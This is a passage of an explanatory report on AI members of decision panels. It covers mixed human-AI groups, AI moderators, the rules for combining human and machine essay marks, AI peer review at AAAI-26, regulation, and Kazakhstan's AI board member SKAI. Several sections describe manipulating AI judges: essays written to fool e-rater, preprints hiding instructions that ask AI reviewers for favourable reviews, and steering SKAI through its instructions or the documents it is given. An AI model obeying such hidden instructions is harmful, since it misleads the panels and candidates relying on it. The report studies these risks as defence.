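| 50% | about 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.725 | People |

Groups with few AI agents and groups with many reached similar levels of agreement, but they did so in different ways and settled on different descriptions. Groups with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in their shared descriptions, while groups with many listed triangles and squares. The result for the smallest share of AI agents is based on only three agents, so it is weak evidence that agents adapt to people when there are few agents in the group.

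The AI agents began with similar descriptions of the figure and changed them less than people did. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI system, then accepted it as more of the group converged on it. Because several agents that start out alike can make one description look like the group's norm, copies of an AI system have an influence that a vote count would not measure.

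Instructions can affect how readily an AI agent compromises. Chen and colleagues tested this with AI agents as a third of the participants. When the agents were told to keep their own descriptions, consensus fell by 9.6%, and their influence on the group's ideas, relative to their influence on its wording, more than doubled. When they were encouraged to adopt their partners' descriptions, that relative influence fell by 43% and consensus didn't change significantly. AESER's rigidity was a technical limit, but an organiser can now partly choose how far an AI member gives way.

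Bargaining involves a more serious conflict of interest than describing a shape. Godazgar and colleagues ran a bargaining game in which two of three players could settle a split of 12 points. People gave less to players labeled "AI" from the start. Players presented as human who faced one opponent of each kind first offered an average of 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the "AI". Players labeled "AI" made a similar distinction, though they couldn't see their own label.

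Players labeled as AI were included in the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labeled as human. They also earned less. About 29% of the earnings gap came from being excluded more often, and the rest came from getting worse terms when they were included. Telling players that the AI acted on behalf of a person made little difference. A person who sends an AI delegate could therefore be included in a deal and still earn less.

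Players with the AI label got less in the bargaining game, even in deals that all three players accepted, so unanimous acceptance is poor evidence of a fair compromise. The AESER teachers, by contrast, deferred to AESER, perhaps because they thought it had some expertise in essays, whereas nobody in the bargaining game had any expertise to defer to. How people treat an AI member therefore probably depends on whether the group is judging something or dividing it.

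### Being outvoted and accepting the result

People on a panel may accept an AI member's arguments and still object to losing a vote to it. Hu and colleagues (2025) studied groups in which AI members could repeatedly outvote a person. According to a summary on the website OAIMA, 175 engineering students each completed 30 bridge-design trials with two AI teammates, Alex and Taylor. All three members had equal votes. If that means a simple majority, the student's vote matters only when Alex and Taylor disagree. The group can choose a bridge that the student voted against and still thinks is worse, so an experiment like this can distinguish losing a vote from giving way.

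Asking everyone whether a process was fair can hide the views of those who lost. In interviews for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), one participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Participants also wanted to see how the group had reached its decision, and one asked how the AI had been programmed. Others valued having an equal vote. People on a mixed panel might feel that giving an AI member an equal vote undermines that equality, even if its judgement is good.

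Perceived fairness may also depend on whether people can see what the AI member did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants decided how much to contribute to a group and received anonymous feedback on the group as a whole. Their ratings of trust, fairness and cohesion didn't differ significantly between groups with a teammate labelled as AI and groups with one labelled as human, though people with the "AI" teammate felt slightly less pressure to do what the group expected. Because the feedback was anonymous, participants couldn't trace an unwelcome result to that teammate, whereas a person could if an AI member visibly cast the deciding vote against them.

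Members who feel no ownership of a decision may not carry it out willingly. *Team Climate in Team-AI Collaboration* (Zercher, Jussupow and Heinzl, 2025) studied how sharing ownership of decisions with a generative AI teammate affects a team's climate, using 85 people in 35 teams. Measuring climate can reveal discontent that doesn't show up in a count of votes.

### The Habermas Machine, a moderator without a vote

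The Habermas Machine is an AI moderator that drafts a common statement from people's written opinions. It has no vote, so only the people decide whether to endorse the text.

Tessler and colleagues published the first experiments with the system in 2024, in which 5,734 participants discussed social and political questions. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The successful statements gave weight to minority criticism while reflecting the majority's position. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population produced similar results.

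A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Critics object that people exchange texts with a machine instead of talking to one another, which may matter if deliberation is supposed to build mutual understanding. The system didn't check facts, so a group could endorse a well-written statement that was wrong. Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a decision with consequences. For example, two people can approve a statement that a school should balance cost and quality, then disagree about whether to close the school.

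Later researchers have tested AI moderators on decisions with a correct answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 138 groups of three chose the best candidate for a job. Each member had some information that the others lacked. A language model that didn't know the right answer sent messages either to the whole group or to each member privately. Groups reached consensus on the best candidate 56.5% of the time with its help and 32.6% without it. People preferred the version that addressed the whole group.

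Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, found a weaker effect in a larger experiment, in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. GPT-4o got quieter members to take part more and groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human moderator significantly improved the final choice. Sharing some of the missing information may not help if the group still lacks the piece that would change its mind. The two experiments used different tasks and instructions, so their results don't show how well AI moderators work in general.

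### Telling compromise from deference

Suppose Ana starts at 60 and the two AI members at 80 and 82, and after the panel of five discusses the project, everyone reports 75. Ana's move to 75 is a compromise only if she still thinks the project deserves 60 and accepts 75 so that the group can finish. She may instead have been persuaded, because an AI member pointed out a merit that she had missed. Or she may have deferred to the AI members, with no idea why the project deserves more but assuming that they know better.

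Researchers could help separate compromise from persuasion and deference by privately asking each member, before and after the discussion, what grade the project deserves and which grades they could accept. If Ana compromises, the grade she thinks the project deserves stays near 60, but the range she could accept widens to include 75. If an argument persuades her or she defers, the grade she says it deserves changes too. The AESER teachers submitted rankings before and after the discussion, but a ranking doesn't show whether a teacher changed her mind or merely accepted the majority's view.

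Persuasion and deference are harder to tell apart. Researchers can show some people only the AI member's grade and others its grade with reasons. If the grade alone moves people just as far, the reasons didn't cause the change. Researchers can also attribute the same message to a person, which would show whether people defer to AI members in particular or to anyone who seems confident. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on moral judgements, with 165 people divided among a control group, an AI group, an AI group with reasoning and a human group. The control group matters because some people change their answers when asked twice, even if nobody has influenced them.

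People's accounts of their reasons are useful but unreliable. For example, the teacher who doubted herself after seeing AESER's ranking might have credited her colleague if nobody had asked about AESER. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) records why teams revised their answers after consulting two AI systems. The possible reasons included agreement between the systems, the team's own knowledge and an AI system's explanation. Teams switched more readily when the systems agreed, and were also more accurate in those cases. Deferring can therefore be sensible, and a high rate of switching doesn't show that people have stopped thinking.

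A better test of harmful deference is how people respond when the AI member is wrong. Researchers can plant a clearly mistaken AI grade with a plausible explanation, then compare how many people follow it with how many follow a correct grade. If the two numbers are close, people are not checking the AI member's work. This is difficult when essays have no agreed grade, but researchers could plant errors that any teacher can verify, such as a false claim that a pupil never answered the question.

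Organisers also need to measure how far the AI members move. In the example, they came down by 5 and 7 marks while Ana, Ben and Chen went up by 15, 10 and 5. If the AI members' instructions never let them move, the people would have to do all the adjusting to reach an agreement. But if the AI members move whenever anyone objects, the group's decision won't reflect what they had noticed in the project. An organiser could run the same discussion with different instructions, as Chen and colleagues did, to see how much an apparent compromise depends on them.

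## AI judges on examination and review panels

Large essay tests have used both human and machine marks for years. A fixed rule combines the separate marks into one, without discussion or negotiation between the markers. Some of the best-documented examples come from ETS, the American non-profit behind the GRE, which graduate schools use for admissions, and TOEFL, a test of English. Its automated marker for GRE essays is called e-rater.

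### A mark that counts or a mark that checks

In *contributory scoring*, the machine's mark counts toward the final mark, for instance through an average with a person's mark, so the machine is an AI member. In *check scoring*, the person's mark stands unless the machine's mark is too far from it. In that case, a second person reads the essay and the final mark is the average of the two human marks (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). The machine's mark can still affect the result because it determines which essays get a second reader.

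My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* summarises research by Davis and Papageorgiou that describes another design, in which the person and the machine assess different qualities of the same performance. According to the summary, TOEFL's speaking test in 2021 used the simpler contributory design, in which both assess the same qualities.

The GRE's current rule is hard to establish. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, described check scoring as of 2015. The human mark stood if it was within half a point of e-rater's, and otherwise ETS averaged two human marks. Inspira Advantage (2026), another such company, reports that ETS averages the human and machine marks when they are close and two human marks when they are not. ETS may have changed its rule between the two accounts, or one of them may be wrong. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that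 e-rater scores each essay on a six-point scale, but gives neither the gap that triggers a second human mark nor a formula. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* uses the same wording. A test taker therefore can't tell from these documents whether the machine's mark counts toward the score.

TOEFL seems to have come to rely more on machine scoring. The *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the test's scoring engines learn from responses that people have marked. The writing engine measures features such as grammatical errors, sentence variety and similarity to the question, and learns which values go with which human marks. People step in when the engine's confidence is low, and they also review a random sample of responses. The blog TOEFL Resources quotes an ETS document as saying that AI "manages most of the scoring", and points out that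 both a person and a machine previously scored every response. But the manual also states that more than one rater scores each test taker's responses, and its account of the scoring gives no rule for combining human and machine marks. If the engine does score alone whenever its confidence is high, it is the only marker of those responses rather than one member of a panel.

### Marks of 3 and 5

Suppose a person gives an essay 3 on a six-point scale and the machine gives it 5. Their average is 4. Under check scoring with a permitted gap of half a point or one point, a second person reads the essay because the marks differ by two points. A group could also take the median of all three marks. The table shows how the final mark depends on the second person's mark.

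| Second person's mark | Average of first person and machine | Check scoring | Median of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

Averaging saves the cost of a second human marker, but it doesn't show why the two marks differ. Check scoring adds a second human marker and then discards the machine's mark, even if the second person agrees with it. If the first person gives an essay 3 and both the machine and the second person give it 5, the essay gets 4, the average of the two human marks. If the permitted gap between the first person and the machine were two points, the first person's 3 would stand.

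Check scoring can also reward a marker for giving a false score. Suppose the first marker wants the essay to get a 6 and expects the machine to give it a 5. If the permitted gap is half a point, the marker can report 5.5 and that mark stands. An honest 6 would bring in the second person, and if that person gave a 4, the final mark would be 5. Under the median rule, the final mark would be 5 whether the first marker reported 5.5 or 6.

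Taking the median requires a second person only when the first person and the machine disagree, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. But exact agreement is rarer than agreement within half a point, so the median would still require more readings than a check that allows a half-point difference.

### How closely machines and people agree

To evaluate TOEFL's engines, two people scored 1,914 writing responses and 1,521 speaking responses. The first two columns of figures below come from Manna and colleagues. The first gives the correlation between the two people's marks, and the second gives the correlation between the machine's marks and the *average* of the two people's.

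| | Two people | Machine and average of two people | Third person and that average, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Speaking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

For writing, the machine appears to agree with people slightly better than they agree with each other. However, an average of two marks contains less random error than one mark, so it is easier to agree with. If two people's marks correlate at $r$, and a third person agrees with each of them equally well, the third person's correlation with their average should be

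$$r\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

assuming that all three spread their marks equally widely. This gives the last column. On this estimate, the machine is nearly as good as another person at marking writing but clearly worse at marking speaking. An early study of GRE essays, which ETS summarised in a newsletter, found a correlation of 0.81 between two people and 0.76 between a person and e-rater.

Correlation can't show whether a machine marks too generously, because adding one point to every machine mark would leave the correlation with human marks unchanged. Correlation can also hide differences between groups of candidates. On the GRE before its major revision, e-rater and human markers gave notably different average marks to essays from some demographic groups. Barkaoui and Woodworth explain that automated systems may use different criteria from human raters or weigh the same criteria differently.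 They cite Ramineni and Williamson's finding that e-rater seems less severe on language than human raters.

The rule for combining marks affects how much of a machine's bias reaches the candidate. If a machine marks one group half a point too high, averaging its mark with a person's passes on a quarter of a point. Check scoring passes on none of the bias directly, and on the older GRE it kept the differences between groups from harming candidates' final marks. A biased checker adds to the cost of marking but may do little harm to the marks. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014) tested this by deliberately introducing a bias, to imitate an engine trained on a weaker group of test takers. The need for extra human marking rose by 5% to 8%, but the agreement of the section scores also rose, probably because more essays had a second human reader.

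Check scoring misses errors that the human marker and the machine share. If both give 3 to an essay that deserves 5, no gap appears and nobody looks at the essay again. This is a realistic risk with engines trained on human marks, because they can learn the markers' prejudices too.

Vendors and trade bodies tend to quote simpler figures. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* mentions a project with more than 91% agreement between AI marks and moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of responses. The association doesn't name the project or explain whether "agreement" means the same mark or a nearby one. The system referred responses to people when its confidence was low, so the figure would be higher if those responses were excluded.

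### AI reviews at a scientific conference

Conferences tried AI in smaller roles before they let it review papers. At NeurIPS in 2024, it helped authors with a submission checklist, and at ICLR in 2025, it gave human reviewers feedback. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger role at AAAI-26, an AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one review labeled as AI-generated and at least two human reviews.

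The AI review contained no score or recommendation, so the system advised the panel but was not a member of it. It did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members and area chairs read all the reviews and decided which papers went on to a second phase, where more people reviewed them. The authors could then respond to every review, including the AI's, before the final decisions.

A language model produced each review in stages. It assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance separately, with tools for running code and searching the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with a donation.

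The organisers tested how well the system found errors they had planted in published papers, and it did substantially better than a language model given a simple request for a review. They also surveyed authors and committee members, who returned 5,834 questionnaires rating individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67) and raising points they hadn't considered (by 0.61). But they thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22).

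The committee members' answers suggest that people and the system noticed different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. If those impressions are right, panels could benefit from combining human and AI reviews. Yet only 13.8% said the AI review had changed how they judged or understood the paper.

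Participation was voluntary, and authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors may welcome criticism more readily when it comes without a score that could get their paper rejected. Senior committee members and area chairs have the most power over the decisions, but they submitted the fewest questionnaires about AI reviews, only 129 against 1,305 from ordinary reviewers. Every paper in full review had an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group to show whether these reviews led to better decisions.

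Giving the system a vote on acceptance would be a much bigger change, since under majority rule its vote would decide every case where two human reviewers disagree.

### Misleading the judge from outside

A strategy-proof rule ensures that panel members can't gain by misreporting their judgments. It doesn't protect the panel from a candidate who writes to please the AI judge, because the members may all honestly report their judgments of a misleading text.

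People can try to fool AI judges into giving them better marks or reviews. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to write essays that would fool an early version of e-rater, an automated essay scorer, and compared its marks with those of two trained readers. The experts were better at getting marks that were too high, as a candidate would want, than marks that were too low. Current engines are very different, so the study shows that the risk is real but not how large it is today. AI reviewers of scientific papers face a similar risk. Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that 17 preprints contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews, though this doesn't show that the instructions worked.

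How much a candidate can gain by misleading the machine depends on the decision rule. Suppose an essay deserves 3 and both human readers would give it that mark, but misleading text raises the machine's mark from 3 to 6. Averaging one reader's mark with the machine's gives 4.5. Under check scoring, the second reader is called in and the result is 3, which is also the median of all three marks. If the second reader gives 4 instead, check scoring gives 3.5 and the median is 4. The false mark can raise the median only as far as the higher of the two human marks.

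This protection depends on enough members not being misled by the text. On the panel of five, the median stays at 70 even if a project report fools both AI members into giving 100. With two more copies of the same model, four of the seven grades would be 100, which would raise the median to 100. Copies are more dangerous here than in an honest vote because a text that fools one of them will probably fool them all.

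At ETS, trained analysts check all GRE essays with software that detects similarity between essays, and content experts also review them. This should help detect memorised or shared text. Referring a response to a person when the engine's confidence is low seems a weaker safeguard, since its confidence may be high even when a candidate has fooled it. Reviewing a random sample catches a trick only if enough candidates use it. A fuller record of human and machine marks would help more, because organisers could look for candidates or schools whose machine marks are repeatedly far above their human marks.

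At AAAI-26, a program checked the finished AI reviews for problems such as ethical concerns or revealed author identities, and a person inspected what it flagged. Some respondents thought the AI review was a safeguard against malicious activity. They have a point, because an AI has no rivals or friends among the authors and so no personal reason to distort a review. But a misleading paper could still lead an impartial AI to write a favourable review, whose arguments could persuade the committee even without a score.

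### What regulators allow

Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explains that the rules require a human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking could also be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition behind the requirement for human judgement, which describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

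Ofqual doesn't count computer-based marking as AI if it uses matrices that human experts have set and the system can't adapt. A program that only looks up grades in a panel's rating matrices would probably fall outside the restriction for the same reason.

Ofqual's position has not softened much. In January, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It updated its policy paper on 16 July 2026 with more emphasis on innovation and growth, but BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports Ofqual's statement that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

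Check scoring fits these rules because people determine every mark, but marking by AI alone breaks them even if people review a sample. Contributory scoring lies in between, since a person also judges the essay but the machine can move the result away from what that person thought right. The ban on sole marking doesn't specify how far the machine may move it.

Appeals are one practical reason for caution. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI marking still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Students can now request a second human review. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports his warning that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. If a panel averaged a person's 3 with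 an AI's 5, someone would have to explain both scores on appeal.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes or job candidates as high-risk, so they may be used only under certain conditions, including human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for exams and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

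The Act does not prescribe a voting rule, but its duty to let people reverse the output seems hard to reconcile with some rules. If two AI members and one recruiter choose a candidate by simple majority, the AI members can overrule the recruiter, so someone would need the power to set the AI votes aside. If that person did so whenever the AI members outvoted the recruiter, the AI votes would have no effect. A hiring panel could instead require at least one human vote for any decision, as the hybrid confirmation tree does, though the courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the duty.

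### How practice compares with the proofs

None of the ETS procedures described here uses a median, the rule best supported by proofs when members might exaggerate. ETS has less need for one because its markers work under constant monitoring and would rarely have a reason to favour a particular candidate. Honest error is therefore a bigger problem than manipulation, and averaging reduces honest errors if they are independent. The case for a median is stronger in a school competition where a teacher may know the pupils.

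The size of the gap between marks that triggers another reading deserves more attention than it gets. A narrower gap catches more mistakes but requires more readings, so the right size depends on how bad a wrong mark is, just as the number of approvals a committee should require depends on how bad a wrong decision is. A mark half a point too low hardly matters to a candidate far above the pass mark, but it can fail one close to it, so a testing body could use a narrower gap near the pass mark.

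Testing bodies avoid some of the problems that AESER's groups had. TOEFL's engines, for example, work only from the candidate's response, so they can't simply copy a human marker's opinion. But a single engine may mark every candidate. If it marks too harshly, it affects the whole year's intake, not just the essays one examiner would have read. England alone issues about 11 million certificates a year. Combining several marks for each essay does little to correct an error that recurs across all the essays.

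Studies of agreement between human and machine marks treat the human marks as the truth, so they can't show that a machine is right when it disagrees with people. No published trial appears to apply averaging, a gap rule and a median to the same essays and then follow the students to see which marks best predicted their later work. There seem to be no outcome data for hiring panels on which an AI system has a vote. A good mark should predict how well the same person writes on another day, whether a person or a machine gave it, and early research at ETS suggests a practical way to start testing this. Brent Bridgeman of ETS studied 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice, and judged different ways of using e-rater against the human marks from one sitting.

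## AI members on company boards

Nearly everything known about AI members on company boards comes from the companies that appointed them. A board makes only a few dozen decisions a year, mostly in private, and there are no correct answers to check them against. Essay marking is easier to study because testing bodies can compare human and machine marks on thousands of essays.

The best-known early case is VITAL, a program that analysed data on life-science companies. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that VITAL had joined its board with an equal vote. Hong Kong law didn't recognise a program as a director, and the firm later described VITAL as an observer. However, the human directors reportedly agreed not to make any investment that VITAL didn't support. If they kept to this, VITAL could veto any investment, which gave it more power than an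 equal vote would have.

### SKAI's appointment and first meeting

Samruk-Kazyna, a fund wholly owned by Kazakhstan's government, holds the country's stakes in railways, energy companies and other large businesses. The Prime Minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs its board. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, dates the election of SKAI (short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to 26 September 2025, six days before the fund presented SKAI to the public.

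SKAI is based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Samruk-Kazyna announced that SKAI analyses internal and external regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund also says that SKAI has "undergone appropriate training", but does not say whether the model was trained on the past decisions or only searches them. A model trained on past decisions may learn to imitate them, while one that searches them can at least show which ones it used.

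Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, reported that SKAI would attend its first meeting "under a testing regime". The fund doesn't seem to have published what it was testing or what result would end the test.

That meeting took place in October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The same passage lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, up from 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The figure of 414 looks wrong, since it would mean fewer contracts than producers. The press office, rather than SKAI, may have made the mistake, but an outsider would need SKAI's original output to find out.

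### Whether SKAI is one of the eight directors

In May 2026 the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) reported that the fund's board had eight members but did not name them. SKAI is almost certainly one of the eight, based on a comparison of KASE's notices with the known changes on the board.

| Date | Change | Human directors | Exchange's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | Kanat Sharlapayev leaves | 6 | 6 |
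| 26 September 2025 | SKAI joins | 6 | |
| 20 December 2025 | Yerbolat Dossayev joins | 7 | |
| 25 March 2026 | Dossayev leaves | 6 | 7 |
| 24 April 2026 | N. Baibazarov joins | 7 | 8 |

The first count comes from KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), the second from a 2026 notice with the same title, and the third from KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). When Dossayev left, the news agency Kazinform named the six remaining people and gave the size of the board as six. The exchange counted seven "people", and the seventh was evidently SKAI. The fund is also inconsistent, since its annual report includes SKAI in the attendance table but profiles only the seven human directors.

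The annual report states that the board decides by simple majority but gives no rule for ties, which are possible because seven people and SKAI make eight votes. If a tied proposal fails, SKAI's vote changes the outcome only when four people support a proposal and three oppose it. SKAI can then block the proposal by voting against it, which makes the vote 4–4. It can't get a proposal passed when three people support it and four oppose it, because its support would only produce a tie.

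Many boards let the chair settle a tie. If this board does, SKAI's vote can change the result only when the Prime Minister and two other human members are outvoted by the other four. SKAI can then vote with the Prime Minister to create a tie, which he settles as chair. So if the Prime Minister votes as the government wishes, an AI member appointed by the government could change a result only in the government's favour.

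When the board had only six human directors, SKAI's vote would have settled any 3–3 split, much like the AI voter that Gersbach adds to even-numbered groups. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job.

### What is known of its votes

Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. In January 2026 Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said in a briefing reported by the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ (2026) that SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven questions. He said it wrote a conclusion on every question and voted based on that conclusion. SKAI and the other directors had voted in favour on almost all of the questions.

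This means SKAI cast between 18 and 42 votes. If the other board members also voted in favour, its votes changed no results. The source's phrase "practically all" doesn't make clear whether SKAI ever voted against a proposal. So few votes can't show whether it approves proposals automatically, because a director who independently opposed one proposal in 20 would still have about a 21% chance of approving 30 in a row.

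The annual report lists SKAI as present at six of the seven meetings held after its election and doesn't explain the absence. Neither the report nor the briefing gives SKAI's vote on any particular proposal, and no written conclusion by SKAI appears to be public. Official accounts of two later meetings, by the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's office in *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026) and the newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, don't mention SKAI. This is only weak evidence that SKAI has become less active, because the accounts don't report how the human directors voted either.

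The case shows that a state fund can give an AI system a board seat and keep it there for more than a year. Nobody has published what the board would have decided without SKAI, so it is unknown whether the board decides better with it.

The fund's claims about transparency also need outside confirmation. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported that in late 2026 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, citing the state's audit chamber, complained that the fund had removed missed targets from its development plan. In November anti-corruption officers had detained Zhakupov on suspicion of corruption-related crimes, according to Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026). The detention does not establish guilt, and neither outlet connects it with SKAI.

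### Why the law expects a human decision

Directors generally owe their company a duty of care, which means informing themselves and using their own judgement, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests above their own. According to Mondaq, courts have often held directors liable for making uninformed decisions rather than wrong ones. How a director reached a decision therefore matters legally, as well as the result. A director who votes with an AI member because it is usually right may have skipped the work that the duty of care requires.

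Directors' duties also require someone who can bear the consequences of a breach, and damages or a ban from boards would have little effect on a program with no money or career.

Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns the company. It cited Article 54 of the law on joint-stock companies in a reply to an association of minority shareholders, which the news agency TASS reported in January 2026. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal responsibility. The association published the reply and also asked the prosecutor general for a legal assessment.

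The regulator's reply isn't a court ruling, and the government didn't remove SKAI. In June 2026 the fund's railway company filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong that describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis" (HKEXnews, chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*). Calling the seat a pilot doesn't obviously answer the regulator's objection. If the regulator is right, a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote could be challenged for lacking a majority among the lawful directors, while a unanimous decision would be much safer.

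### The case for artificial fiduciaries

The legal scholar Zhaoyi Li argued in 2024 that AI systems could serve as independent directors. *Bots as Corporate Directors* (Heminway, 2026) reviews her argument. Li thinks an AI director could reduce some problems with human directors, who may put their own interests first, be less independent than they appear, or vary in the quality of their work. The AI would always be in the minority on the board, and its role would lie "between a human fiduciary and a tool". A *fiduciary* is someone who must act in another's interest, as a director must for a company.

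Li accepts that this would require new law. Legislators would have to drop the rule that directors must be natural persons, require a certain number of human directors, and set the AI directors' voting rights and terms of office. Shareholders would gain a right to sue an AI director. Its duty of care would depend partly on the quality of its training data, and its duty of loyalty on the impartiality of the people who programmed it.

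Li also considers several objections. An AI director could absorb its programmers' biases while looking objective. Human directors might give its view too much weight. People may be unable to explain its decisions, and it would lack human emotion and moral judgement. She responds with particular technologies and board procedures that could reduce these risks. Her reply is reasonable on bias, which people can test for, but less convincing on moral judgement, because directors would first have to agree on what counts as a good answer.

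Heminway isn't persuaded that boards should appoint AI directors now, and thinks many questions remain open. But she points out that directors already rely on public AI tools that aren't adapted to board work, and asks how different that is from what Li proposes. An AI member with a recorded vote might be easier to hold to account than a chatbot that a director consults privately.

The right to sue is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Li builds on a proposal by Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson that companies could hire a firm to provide their board services. Such a firm could have assets and insurance. Officials in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, are pursuing a related idea. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity for AI systems would create a defined party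 to hold responsible and seek damages from.

A Delaware proposal would create an "artificial intelligence company", with an AI agent in place of a human manager. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* explains that one person or organisation would have to keep the company adequately funded and would lose limited liability by failing to do so. A draft bill published by Spotlight Delaware (2026) would confine such companies to a supervised trial. The proposal shows how the law could require funding to back an AI system's decisions, but it concerns companies run by an AI, not an AI's vote on a human board. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that one of the proposal's two authors would run the scheme and the other founded the firm that is building it.

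### Who could steer the vote

The fund calls SKAI an independent member, but the government has several ways to influence it. As sole shareholder, the government appoints directors and can dismiss them early. Ospanov said that the government's ministry of artificial intelligence owns SKAI's language model. SKAI runs on a computer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. None of this shows that anyone has interfered with a vote.

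A company's owner can change an AI board member's instructions between meetings without having to announce it, and the AI member would probably not object. The owner can also replace human directors, but removing them is public, and the stock exchange reported it when Sharlapayev and Dossayev left. A human director under pressure can also refuse, resign or speak to the press.

An update from the supplier could change how SKAI weighs risk, even if nobody at the fund asked for it. A supplier may also have an interest in a decision, such as whether to spend more on AI. Under Kazakhstan's company law, directors must declare an interest in a transaction and abstain from voting on it. A human director whose work depended on Kazakhtelecom would presumably disclose this before a vote on a contract with the company.

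The easiest way to influence SKAI may be to choose the documents it receives. Suppose managers propose a pipeline and the board requires a return of 10%. The managers forecast 12%, and an outside consultant forecasts 7%. If SKAI receives only the managers' forecast, it can reason correctly and still support a bad project. A human director could call the consultant. SKAI doesn't use the open internet, according to Ospanov. This protects the fund's secrets but makes SKAI more dependent on the people who supply its files.

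Past board decisions are a subtler influence. If the board has approved nearly everything since 2008, a system that learns from its record may learn to approve most proposals. This could explain SKAI's votes so far, but so could a run of sound proposals.

SKAI may be less independent of management than its description suggests. Samruk-Kazyna also uses the name SKAI for a family of AI assistants in procurement, finance, investment and other departments, which it plans to merge into one. The technology site Profit.kz reports that the fund wants AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. The fund doesn't make clear how much the board member and these assistants share a model or data. If they share both, the same system could help prepare a proposal and then vote on it, and its approval would add little independent scrutiny.

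### Why a strategy-proof rule doesn't help

Majority rule is strategy-proof in a yes-or-no vote, meaning that no member can gain by voting against their own preference. But it doesn't stop people from manipulating how SKAI decides its vote. Someone could change SKAI's goals by rewriting its instructions, or withhold the consultant's forecast so that it votes on incomplete evidence. SKAI would still be voting honestly in both cases. A candidate who writes to please an AI examiner exploits the same weakness, though on a board the person doing so may be its owner or one of its members.

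### Safeguards that would

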